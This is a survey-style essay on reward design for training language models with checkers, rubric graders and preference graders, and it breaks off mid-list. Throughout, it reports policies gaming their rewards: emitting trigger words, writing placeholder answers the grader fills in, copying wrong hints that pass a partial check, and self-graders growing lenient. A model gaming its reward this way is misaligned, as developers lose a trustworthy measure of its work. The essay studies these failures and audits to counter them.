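With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of exactly 1, and wrong ones 0. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising would cancel it. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and noisy. The method also assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance, which is false for many real checkers.

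### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Now suppose the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a fifth of all wrong answers, and always rejects the others. The false positive rate a is still 0.2 and J is still 0.7, but this kind of wrong answer gets a reward of 1 every time, while a correct answer gets 0.9 on average. As the policy produces more of these wrong answers, a rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.1. If the checker never rejected a correct answer (b = 0), both would get 1, so the reward still wouldn't favor correct answers over these wrong ones, which may be easier to produce.

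Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The true answers are easy to compute, so they could add errors to a perfect checker and track the policy's real accuracy throughout. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training. For systematic errors, they made the checker accept any output containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

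The trigger words had such different effects because the policy answered differently when it used each one. When it used "Certainly", it opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. When it used "python", it wrote code that was never run and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger. Training collapsed when a frequent trigger came with worse answers than usual, and accuracy stalled when it came with better ones. Rare triggers that came with worse answers tended to disappear.

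A low initial error rate did not prevent the checker from harming training. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true sum. The false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When the researchers halved the range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the true sum or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the policy ended up worse, probably because training pushed every estimate in one direction.

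Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, a model from another family, confused the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the policy cannot avoid the false negatives and cannot learn that subject.

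Naturally occurring checker errors vary in how much they harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to infer a rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels. After training, one model listed the labels without any rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. By contrast, incomplete unit tests for simple Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. A systematic error seems dangerous when the policy can find a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts and produce it often enough for training to reinforce it.

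### A cheap grader that works and a checker that fails

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much such errors matter. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Twelve graders, chosen from 52, supplied the rewards by marking each answer against a list of requirements. Three of the strongest available models then scored the trained policies.

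As a grader for the eight-billion-parameter policy, Gemma 4 26B came within one point out of 100 of the best grader on average and cost 98.8% less than the reference graders. Picking the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, but 6.2 on the full medical set, where it achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Agreement with the reference graders was a poor predictor of which grader would train the best policy. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 on the medical questions, compared with 0.46 for Grok's.

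In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a checker with a known gap. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

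No one could have detected this from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove it by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. The policy, the checker and the rewards are the same in both, so the records are identical. Any alarm that relies only on the record will therefore go off in both cases or in neither. Telling the cases apart takes information from outside the record, such as which digits the checker reads, so better logging cannot help.

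Their remedy is to audit some or all of the accepted outputs. For the wrong ones, the method calculates the change to the model that would make them less probable, removes any part of that change that would slow the rise in acceptance, and adds the rest to the normal update. This checker accepts every correct output, so if acceptance keeps rising while accepted errors become rarer, correct outputs must become more common. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

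The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues used graders whose mistakes apparently gave the policy no easy way to earn reward, while Moya and colleagues put an easy way to earn reward in every prompt. Both experiments are limited as evidence. Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for exploitable errors, and their reference graders may share biases with the cheap ones. Moya and colleagues' model had practised copying before the experiment began. In Moya and colleagues' simpler simulations, correctness and acceptance rose together when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

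Plesner and colleagues also report a failure that looks more like Moya's. When Qwen3 8B graded itself, the trained policy scored below the untrained model, even though the grader agreed fairly well with the references (0.76 out of 1). In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline when one model both wrote and graded answers. The likely cause they identified was that the model could raise its reward by grading more leniently. The model's reward rose while its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

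### Estimating a checker's error rates

Developers can estimate both error rates by applying a trusted evaluation to random samples of accepted and rejected outputs. Take the checker with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 on problems where one output in ten is correct:

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Rejected | 10 | 720 | 730 |

A sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about 67 wrong ones. This share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of all wrong outputs that the checker accepts (180 of 900, or 20%). To calculate that rate, developers need to scale the counts from the accepted and rejected samples up to the totals they represent. The false negative rate is harder to measure this way, because a sample of 100 rejected outputs would contain only one or two correct ones. It takes less work to write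 known correct answers in many notations and count how many the checker rejects.

An average error rate cannot show whether the policy can exploit the errors, so someone should also read the wrongly accepted outputs and sort them by type. If one type becomes more common between two audits, the policy may be learning to produce it. Even if an audit of 300 accepted outputs finds no errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could still be as high as 1%. Writing wrong outputs designed to pass the checker can expose gaps that a random sample misses.

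Audits, like tests of raters, go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

Audits used as a training signal cost far more than audits used for measurement. If a checker accepts 60% of the 96,000 outputs in a training run, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs requires 14,400 audits, or $216,000 at $15 each. Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that replaced the faulty checker with the true one at regular intervals. Using the true checker on one step in ten largely fixed the stalled runs, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

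### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

When no checker can recognise a correct answer but a good one already exists, developers can use the model's own probabilities. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the training program then calculates how probable the known answer is as the next piece of text. Reasoning that makes the known answer more probable earns more:

reward = log(probability of the known answer, given the question and the reasoning)

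Taking the logarithm of the probability matters for long answers. If the model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.90, the probability of the whole answer is about 10⁻²³. Raising each token's probability to 0.91 brings it to about 3 × 10⁻²¹, still practically zero as a reward. The logarithm rises from −52.7 to −47.2, a difference large enough to train on.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested both versions on two models with three billion parameters each. On mathematics problems with short answers, the logarithmic reward did about as well as an ordinary checker when the model always chose its most probable next token. Llama solved 43.3% of one set after training with the logarithmic reward, against 42.7% after training with the checker. When the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities,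 the logarithmic reward did worse, with 34.7% against 41.4%.

On long proofs, the models learned almost nothing from the plain probability reward. The logarithmic reward improved their predictions of the known proofs, but only to the level of ordinary imitation without reasoning. At the start of training, shorter reasoning went with a higher probability for the known answer, so training removed the reasoning, and Llama's shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Forcing the models to keep their reasoning made their results worse.

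A more basic limit for new work is that the method rewards closeness to an answer someone has already written. A correct proof by a different route does not raise the probability of the stored proof. Gupta and Joshi report that such rewards give too little credit even to correct paraphrases.

### Graders for proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check without a translation. Shao and colleagues trained a grader to read such proofs directly. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The grader had to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score:

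grader's reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward also had a loophole, because the grader could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while listing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, again on expert scores, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the first grader's fault lists, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

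The policy then trained against the grader. It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the assessment accurately described its faults, but it earned nothing if the assessment rated the proof perfect. The policy could therefore earn more by finding and repairing faults before finishing.

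As the policy improved, the experts needed more time to find its errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The grader examined each new proof several times, and the second grader checked any faults it reported. If the second grader confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no examination found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

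For the hardest problems, the system generated and repaired many proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. Experts then marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90.

Sixty-four examinations by one model give less assurance than 64 independent ones would. If each had an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular fault, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But if the model cannot recognise the fault, every examination will miss it. Different models also share blind spots, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading graders provided about as much information as two independent ones. The automatic labels make this worse, because a proof with an undetected fault receives a score of 1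 and trains the next grader to accept the same mistake. To catch such faults, experts need to keep reading a random sample of the proofs that passed every examination.

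## Grade correctness and quality where no program can check

A research plan has no final answer to compare, no tests to run and no formal proof to check. Experts cannot score every plan in a training run, so developers use graders. The easiest method is to have a grader score each plan out of ten. But a single score does not show the reasons behind it, and Hosking and colleagues found that it can obscure factual errors. With a rubric, the grader instead checks a list of separate requirements one by one.

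### Rubrics from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A researcher states a goal and its constraints, and the model proposes a method and experiments. Training needed thousands of goals, each with its own rubric, and the team extracted both from published papers:

1. A language model reads a paper and describes up to three insights in it that seem new to the model.
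2. For each insight, it writes the goal that the researchers faced before they had the insight, 15 requirements that a good plan must meet, and a reference solution.
3. A second model cuts the 15 requirements to 10, scores each set of goal, rubric and solution, and keeps the best one.

For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper. One sample goal is to design an automatic system that improves the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. Half of its rubric repeats constraints from the goal, such as the requirement that the system work without human help. The other half adds requirements that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

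The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before training. It saw the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy saw only the goal. This made grading much easier than planning, because it takes less skill to notice that a plan lacks a stopping rule than to realise it needs one. Freezing the grader also kept it from becoming more lenient during training, as Dash and colleagues' self-grading model probably did.

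For each requirement, the grader found the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines it violated. The guidelines require that this part

- handles everything in the requirement,
- is detailed and specific,
- has no overlooked flaws,
- is well justified,
- is efficient in cost and effort,
- raises no ethical problems, and
- is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A requirement counted as met only if the list of violations was empty.

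reward = requirements met ÷ requirements in the rubric − penalty

In early runs without a length limit, plans became much longer. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each requirement, and graders tend to favour length. A penalty therefore applied to any plan over 750 words, although the policy could reason at any length before writing the plan. Small graders were also too lenient, so the instructions made the grader list a plan's weaknesses before checking any requirement.

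### One plan, five requirements

Take the lake from the invented case at the start. Suppose the goal is to test, within one year, whether the new dam caused the fish deaths in July. The policy proposes opening the dam's gates for a week in April, measuring oxygen and algae every week until the end of August, and blaming the dam if oxygen stays higher than it did this year. A shortened rubric might produce these grades:

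| Requirement | What the plan offers | Guideline violated | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the spring flood, at least briefly | open gates for a week in April | none | yes |
| Track oxygen through July | weekly readings until the end of August | none | yes |
| Measure dead algae on the lake bed | "algae", with no place or method | detailed and specific | no |
| Rule out a change in the weather | a comparison with this year only | no overlooked flaws | no |
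| Finish within a year | April to August | none | yes |

The plan meets three of five requirements, so its reward is 0.6. A grader that ignored the guidelines might accept the mention of algae and give 0.8. If the penalty is 1, the same plan spread over 800 words would earn −0.4.

The policy can earn another 0.2 by explaining how to sample the lake bed, and 0.2 more by adding a nearby lake without a dam for comparison. Both changes would improve the study. But a plan that compared 20 other lakes below new dams, and never touched the gates, would fail the first requirement even if it answered the question equally well. Rubrics extracted from a single paper can penalize good plans in this way for using a different method. For example, the sample rubric on software tools requires exploration by trial and error, presumably because the original researchers used it.

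### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained model with plans from the same model before training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of those. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

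| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more sound? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained plans covered more and were more rigorous, but they were also more complicated. The training grader probably caused the added complexity. As training went on, it gave the plans higher marks for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in training, rated them less efficient. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

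The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the items, but a rubric of sensible items can still omit something important, and a grader can misapply it. When three leading models graded the plans instead, agreement between their majority verdict and the experts' consensus was low (kappa = 0.297). A single grade is therefore a weak guide to experts' opinion of a plan, but averages over many plans can still show which model is better.

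Such averages are the only evidence for medical goals and for recent preprints from other sciences, where the three models' grades show relative improvements of 12–22%. No medical expert judged the medical plans. A model trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, so the training may have taught general habits, such as stating controls, more than subject knowledge. In the later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok-4-Thinking for 59.6% of goals.

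In experiments with a smaller model, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the model's plans met 12.0% of requirements before training. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions reduced this to 3.4%, because it copied their style and stopped following explicit instructions. Training on rubric rewards raised it to 29.7%. Rubric training reached 20.9% without the goal-specific requirements and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

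The reward does not measure novelty. Goel and colleagues left judgements of novelty and scientific value to the researcher who sets the goal. Graders of novelty must be tested separately. The experts read the plans but did not carry them out, so the 73.4% figure for research outcomes is a forecast.

### Requirements that the grader judges badly

Goal-specific rubrics need a source paper for each goal. *EvoIdeator* (2026) avoids this by using the same nine-item checklist for every idea. Five items concern rigour (grounding in earlier work, feasibility, the research problem, risks and method), and the other four concern layout, writing, innovation and length. To give rigour priority, the reward counts only the five rigour items if an idea meets at least four of them, and all nine items otherwise.

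As printed, this formula can lower the reward when an idea improves. An idea that meets three rigour items and all four others earns 7. If the policy then repairs the method and meets a fourth rigour item, the reward drops to 4. The trained model still improved, according to a grader not used in training, with the largest gain in writing. The share of first drafts with acceptable writing rose from 75% to 96%, while the share with an adequate method rose from 8% to 18%.

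Even a well-chosen requirement is useless if the grader's verdict on the same answer changes from one reading to the next. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having the grader judge each answer five times on every requirement. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a medical question. If eight pass a requirement all five times and the other eight fail it all five times, the requirement separates the answers reliably. If every answer passes two or three times, the differences are probably chance, but GRPO would still turn them into advantages.

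Yin and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in a requirement's average verdicts comes from lasting differences between answers:

reliability = Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

K is the number of times the grader judges each answer, and φ is the share of the variation in single verdicts that comes from lasting differences. With five verdicts, a φ of 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.36 and a φ of 0.3 gives 0.68. The method keeps a requirement if its reliability is probably at least one half or if there is too little evidence to decide. Otherwise, it drops the requirement from the reward for that group.

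On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the grader's verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the requirements in the training signal. Dropping the unreliable requirements raised average test scores by 3.09 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.66 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. The comparison runs also averaged repeated verdicts, so the improvement came from dropping requirements. Going from five verdicts to seven required 40% more grading and changed almost nothing.

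Stable verdicts can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the grader always give its most probable verdict, it became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. A grader that misreads a requirement the same way every time would pass the reliability test. On 100 samples from each of two benchmarks, however, three experts agreed with over 95% of the training signal that remained after filtering. But the same grader seems to have scored both the training and test outputs, so some of the improvement in test scores may reflect that grader's biases.

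### Debate among graders

A grader that uses a checklist can miss a plan's central idea. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) graded only that idea. They gave the policy a research question from a real paper, with every trace of the solution removed, and rewarded a proposal only if its core method matched the paper's. They chose this test because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. The papers were all newer than the policy's training data, so the policy could not have memorised the solutions.

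The policy learned to exploit the early graders by writing long ideas, vague ideas, and eventually placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." that contained no idea. The grader had been given the paper's abstract. While reasoning about the placeholder, it filled in the missing idea itself, found that this matched the abstract, and gave full reward.

The final version used three copies of one model. Two of them, called analysts, split the real and proposed ideas into components, compared them, and read each other's assessments. The third, the evaluator, read the exchange and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one case, an analyst first leaned towards rejecting a proposal because it lacked several details from the abstract, but changed its assessment after the other analyst argued that those details were secondary to the method. The analysts did not have to defend opposite sides, so this was closer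 to a committee discussion than a formal debate.

Seven experts had labelled 177 proposals as matches or not. When a single grader gave the reward, 85% of the proposals it rewarded were true matches. This rose to 90.6% with one analyst and an evaluator, and to 100% with two analysts, but the two-analyst version rewarded only 30% of the true matches. Other arrangements were even stricter. A larger panel that included a moderator and a critic rewarded only 3.3% of true matches when its evaluator was removed.

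Rejecting good ideas is safer than rewarding bad ones, but it slows training because the policy learns nothing from a group of proposals that gets no reward. Suppose one proposal in ten is a true match and the policy writes proposals in groups of eight. A perfect grader would give no reward to 43% of groups, while a grader that rewards 30% of true matches and nothing else would give no reward to 78%.

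The perfect score is also less certain than it looks. If half of the 177 proposals were matches, the panel would have rewarded about 27 of them. With no errors among 27, the true share of errors could still be as high as about 11%. Salimi and colleagues had also tested more than 50 instructions for the grader on the same labelled set, so they may have picked a version that suits those examples.

Experts then scored ideas for 30 open questions contributed by doctoral students. On a 5-point scale, the trained model scored higher than the original model for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Some of the gain in novelty may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Salimi and colleagues accept that their reward may favour ideas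 that resemble well-known work. A proposal gets no reward if it solves the problem in a better way than the paper does.

### Graders trained on readers' choices

A short story has no original method to match and no obvious list of requirements, so another approach is to train the grader on what readers choose. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people answer the same writing prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. It contains 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing, and the story with more votes in each pair is treated as the preferred one.

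Raw votes are poor labels because older stories have had longer to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. They required at least ten votes per story and a clear difference between the two totals. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length stopped predicting the winner. A small grader trained without the control for age reached only about 65% accuracy. One trained without the control for length reached about 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

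One type of grader gives each story a score and learns from the difference within each pair:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred story − score of other story)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that readers will choose the preferred story. If the preferred story scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred story's score relative to the other story's.

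The most accurate trained graders chose the preferred story in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the most accurate untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a grader to write out its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%, although written reasoning usually helps in mathematics. Readers may respond to humour or surprise in ways that a written argument captures poorly.

The grader's accuracy on human stories didn't carry over well to stories by models, which are what a policy would produce. Fein and colleagues had two models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story the grader ranked first with the one it ranked last. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%. These pairs should have been the easiest to judge, though readers disagree about fiction too often to expect 100%. On five other writing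 benchmarks, the grader's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%.

Votes also reward jokes, good timing and well-known authors. Graders trained on citations have a similar problem with fashionable topics.

### Preference for machine-written text

An untrained grader can be worse than a weak one if it consistently prefers the wrong text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of high-quality academic papers, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and had a grader compare the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and graders, and every comparison ran in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text.

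The graders chose the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which graded. Using a rubric made the grading worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for producing each paper's rubric, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Rubrics help only if their requirements reflect what makes expert work good, and a model may fill a rubric with qualities its own writing already has.

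This bias is broader than a model's preference for its own output, because the tests also paired each writer with the other company's grader. Choosing a grader from another model family may not remove it. A policy trained against such a grader gets more reward for writing like a model than like an expert.

Li and colleagues corrected the bias by starting from the human text. They gave an optimising model the current instructions for writing rubrics, the score difference between human and machine sections, and specific examples. The model then revised the instructions to increase the difference. After several rounds, the rubrics scored human sections higher on papers the optimiser had not seen. The policy can then train against these rubrics until the difference disappears, and the process starts again with the policy's new writing.

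The method assumes that the human section is better, which is usually reasonable for carefully selected papers. But a rubric can also widen the score gap between human and model sections by rewarding habits that mark a text as human without making it better. The policy would then learn to make its text look human. Asking experts to choose between sections without knowing who wrote them would show whether the rubrics measure quality or only these habits.

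### Sensitivity to framing

The wording of a grader's instructions can change its verdicts more than the quality of the work does. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if a proposed experiment could answer its question. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled the proposals using the original reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers with middling scores or reviewers who disagreed.

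Under the standard instructions, the models labelled each proposal sound or unsound. Under the strict instructions, they had to label it unsound unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. The original reviewers had seen full papers with results, so 12 researchers also labelled 327 of the proposals from the same text the models received, with one researcher per proposal.

| Labels | Instructions | Unsound proposals accepted | Sound proposals accepted | J |
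|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 0.18 |
| Original reviewers | strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 0.16 |
| Researchers who saw only the proposal | standard | 64.8% | 91.1% | 0.26 |
| Researchers who saw only the proposal | strict | 15.0% | 32.5% | 0.18 |

The last column is the factor J from the discussion of checkers, here the share of sound proposals accepted minus the share of unsound ones accepted. The strict instructions cut false positives by about three quarters, but J did not rise. On average, the models accepted fewer proposals of both kinds and were no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

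The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 did best under the standard instructions, with a J of 0.39 on the reviewers' labels. Under the strict instructions it rejected all 1,099 proposals, so a policy trained on those verdicts would learn nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions, from a J of 0.25 to 0.39. A developer therefore has to test each grader on examples with trusted labels, using the exact instructions the grader will be given in training.

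Ho and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The false positive rate was about the same on recent papers the models could not have seen in training. A grader that searched the literature still accepted 65.7% of the unsound proposals at its best threshold. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models can detect an obvious mismatch, but they miss the subtler mistakes real researchers make. A policy trained to win approval is therefore likely to remove the obvious faults first and keep the subtler ones.

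### AI reviewers against paid experts

Peer review is the usual trusted way to evaluate scientific papers, so an AI system that reviewed papers better than experts would be an attractive grader. King and Worthington (2026) argue in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that such systems now exist. They used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve papers before submission. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality.

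Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with web search and instructions written for an AI system. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former editors of major journals compared a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because AI judges may favour AI text, King and Worthington also tested versions of the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the papers.

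Nine days later, Heng Li objected to both sets of judges in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li argued that one AI model may rate another's review highly because the two reason alike, and doubted that the former editors read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth. The comparison of paper sections in *Aligning Autoresearch* gives the first objection some support, since graders there favoured machine-written text from either company. Rewriting the human reviews controls for style, but not for any view the models share about which faults are worth mentioning.

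Studies that asked better-informed judges have mixed results. In one that Heng Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher than AI ones on everything except clarity and politeness. In a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, authors preferred AI reviews in more categories than human ones, but complained of weak judgement about the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Heng Li accepts that authors are not neutral, because they may prefer the review that would give them less work. The CMU Paper Reviewer project had expert scientists judge every point in each review. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, a strong result for a model older than the one King and Worthington tested, but it did worse on slightly more than half.

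The two sides also have different uses in mind. The Harvard service gives authors suggestions they are free to ignore. Heng Li is concerned with journals, where authors must respond to every point, and a list of 30 minor complaints can take weeks to answer. No study has yet measured the effects of AI reviews at journals, and King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision.

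The most promising use of AI reviews in training is to find faults. Even Heng Li agrees that models are good at spotting errors, and Goel and colleagues found that their grader became stricter and agreed better with stronger models when it listed weaknesses first. Turning a list of faults into a reward is harder because the grader must also identify which faults are fatal. The 12 models in SoundnessBench wrote a detailed justification before every verdict but still approved most of the unsound proposals under the standard instructions.

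## Test whether an idea is new and whether it adds insight

A grader can list every flaw in a research plan and still miss that someone published the same plan ten years ago. Goel and colleagues left novelty out of their reward, and Salimi and colleagues rewarded similarity to real papers because models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. Novelty can mean three different things, so developers who want to reward it first have to decide which they mean.

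### Three kinds of novelty

An idea can be called new because no earlier work contains its substance, because the model rarely produces it, or because its wording combines words that few earlier texts use together.

In the invented case of the lake, the answer about the dam would be old if an engineer had already given it in a forgotten report and new otherwise, whether the model produced it once in a thousand attempts or every time. A model could also restate the false heatwave explanation as "thermal forfeiture of the lake's breath", a phrase probably nobody has used before, but the explanation would still be old.

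A program can count how often an idea turns up among the model's own outputs, which is how rewards for variety work, or how often a sequence of words appears in earlier text. Testing whether an idea is new to the world requires comparing it with everything other people have done, and no complete index of that exists.

Testing for novelty also requires deciding whether to give credit for combinations, since most new ideas consist largely of old parts. Two graders can agree on every fact about an idea and still disagree about its novelty if only one of them gives that credit. Schopf and Färber (2026) accept in *Is this Idea Novel?* that an unseen combination of known elements can be novel. On their scale from 1 to 5, an idea that combines known approaches in a new way scores 3, an idea with aspects absent from earlier work scores 4, and one that might also open up new research directions scores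 5.

### Correct solutions that were not new

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects the many unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how GPT-5 was credited with solving some of them. On October 12, 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised the model's literature search, writing that it had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported ten more such problems that were "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Futurism's *Do the Math* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found existing work that solved them, and that Weil deleted the post.

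The mistake was to assume that a problem listed as open had never been solved, when a list can only reflect the solutions its curator knows about. A test of correctness would not have caught this, since a published solution is as correct as a new one. If developers rewarded a policy for solving problems on such a list, it could earn the reward by retrieving forgotten papers. The list also depends on how its curator interprets the problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

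Models have since produced new results on such problems. *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Erdős posed in 1946. The mathematicians who verified the proof considered it a novel breakthrough. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a more systematic test that uses 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. Lean can check those solutions, but confirming that the problems were really open requires a literature search.

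### A new theorem with missing credit

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lean had checked the proof, but a committee of five physicists and mathematicians still had to decide what it established, and withheld it from publication in the meantime. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

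Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

A single novelty score would be misleading here, because a 1 would credit the model with other people's methods and a 0 would give no credit for a theorem that nobody had proved before. Full reward for the whole proof would also leave the policy with no incentive to cite its sources. The committee reviews correctness and fairness of attribution separately, and a training signal can do the same by scoring each part of an output.

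### How to search earlier work

1. Break the output into separate contributions, such as a claim, a mechanism, a method and a use.
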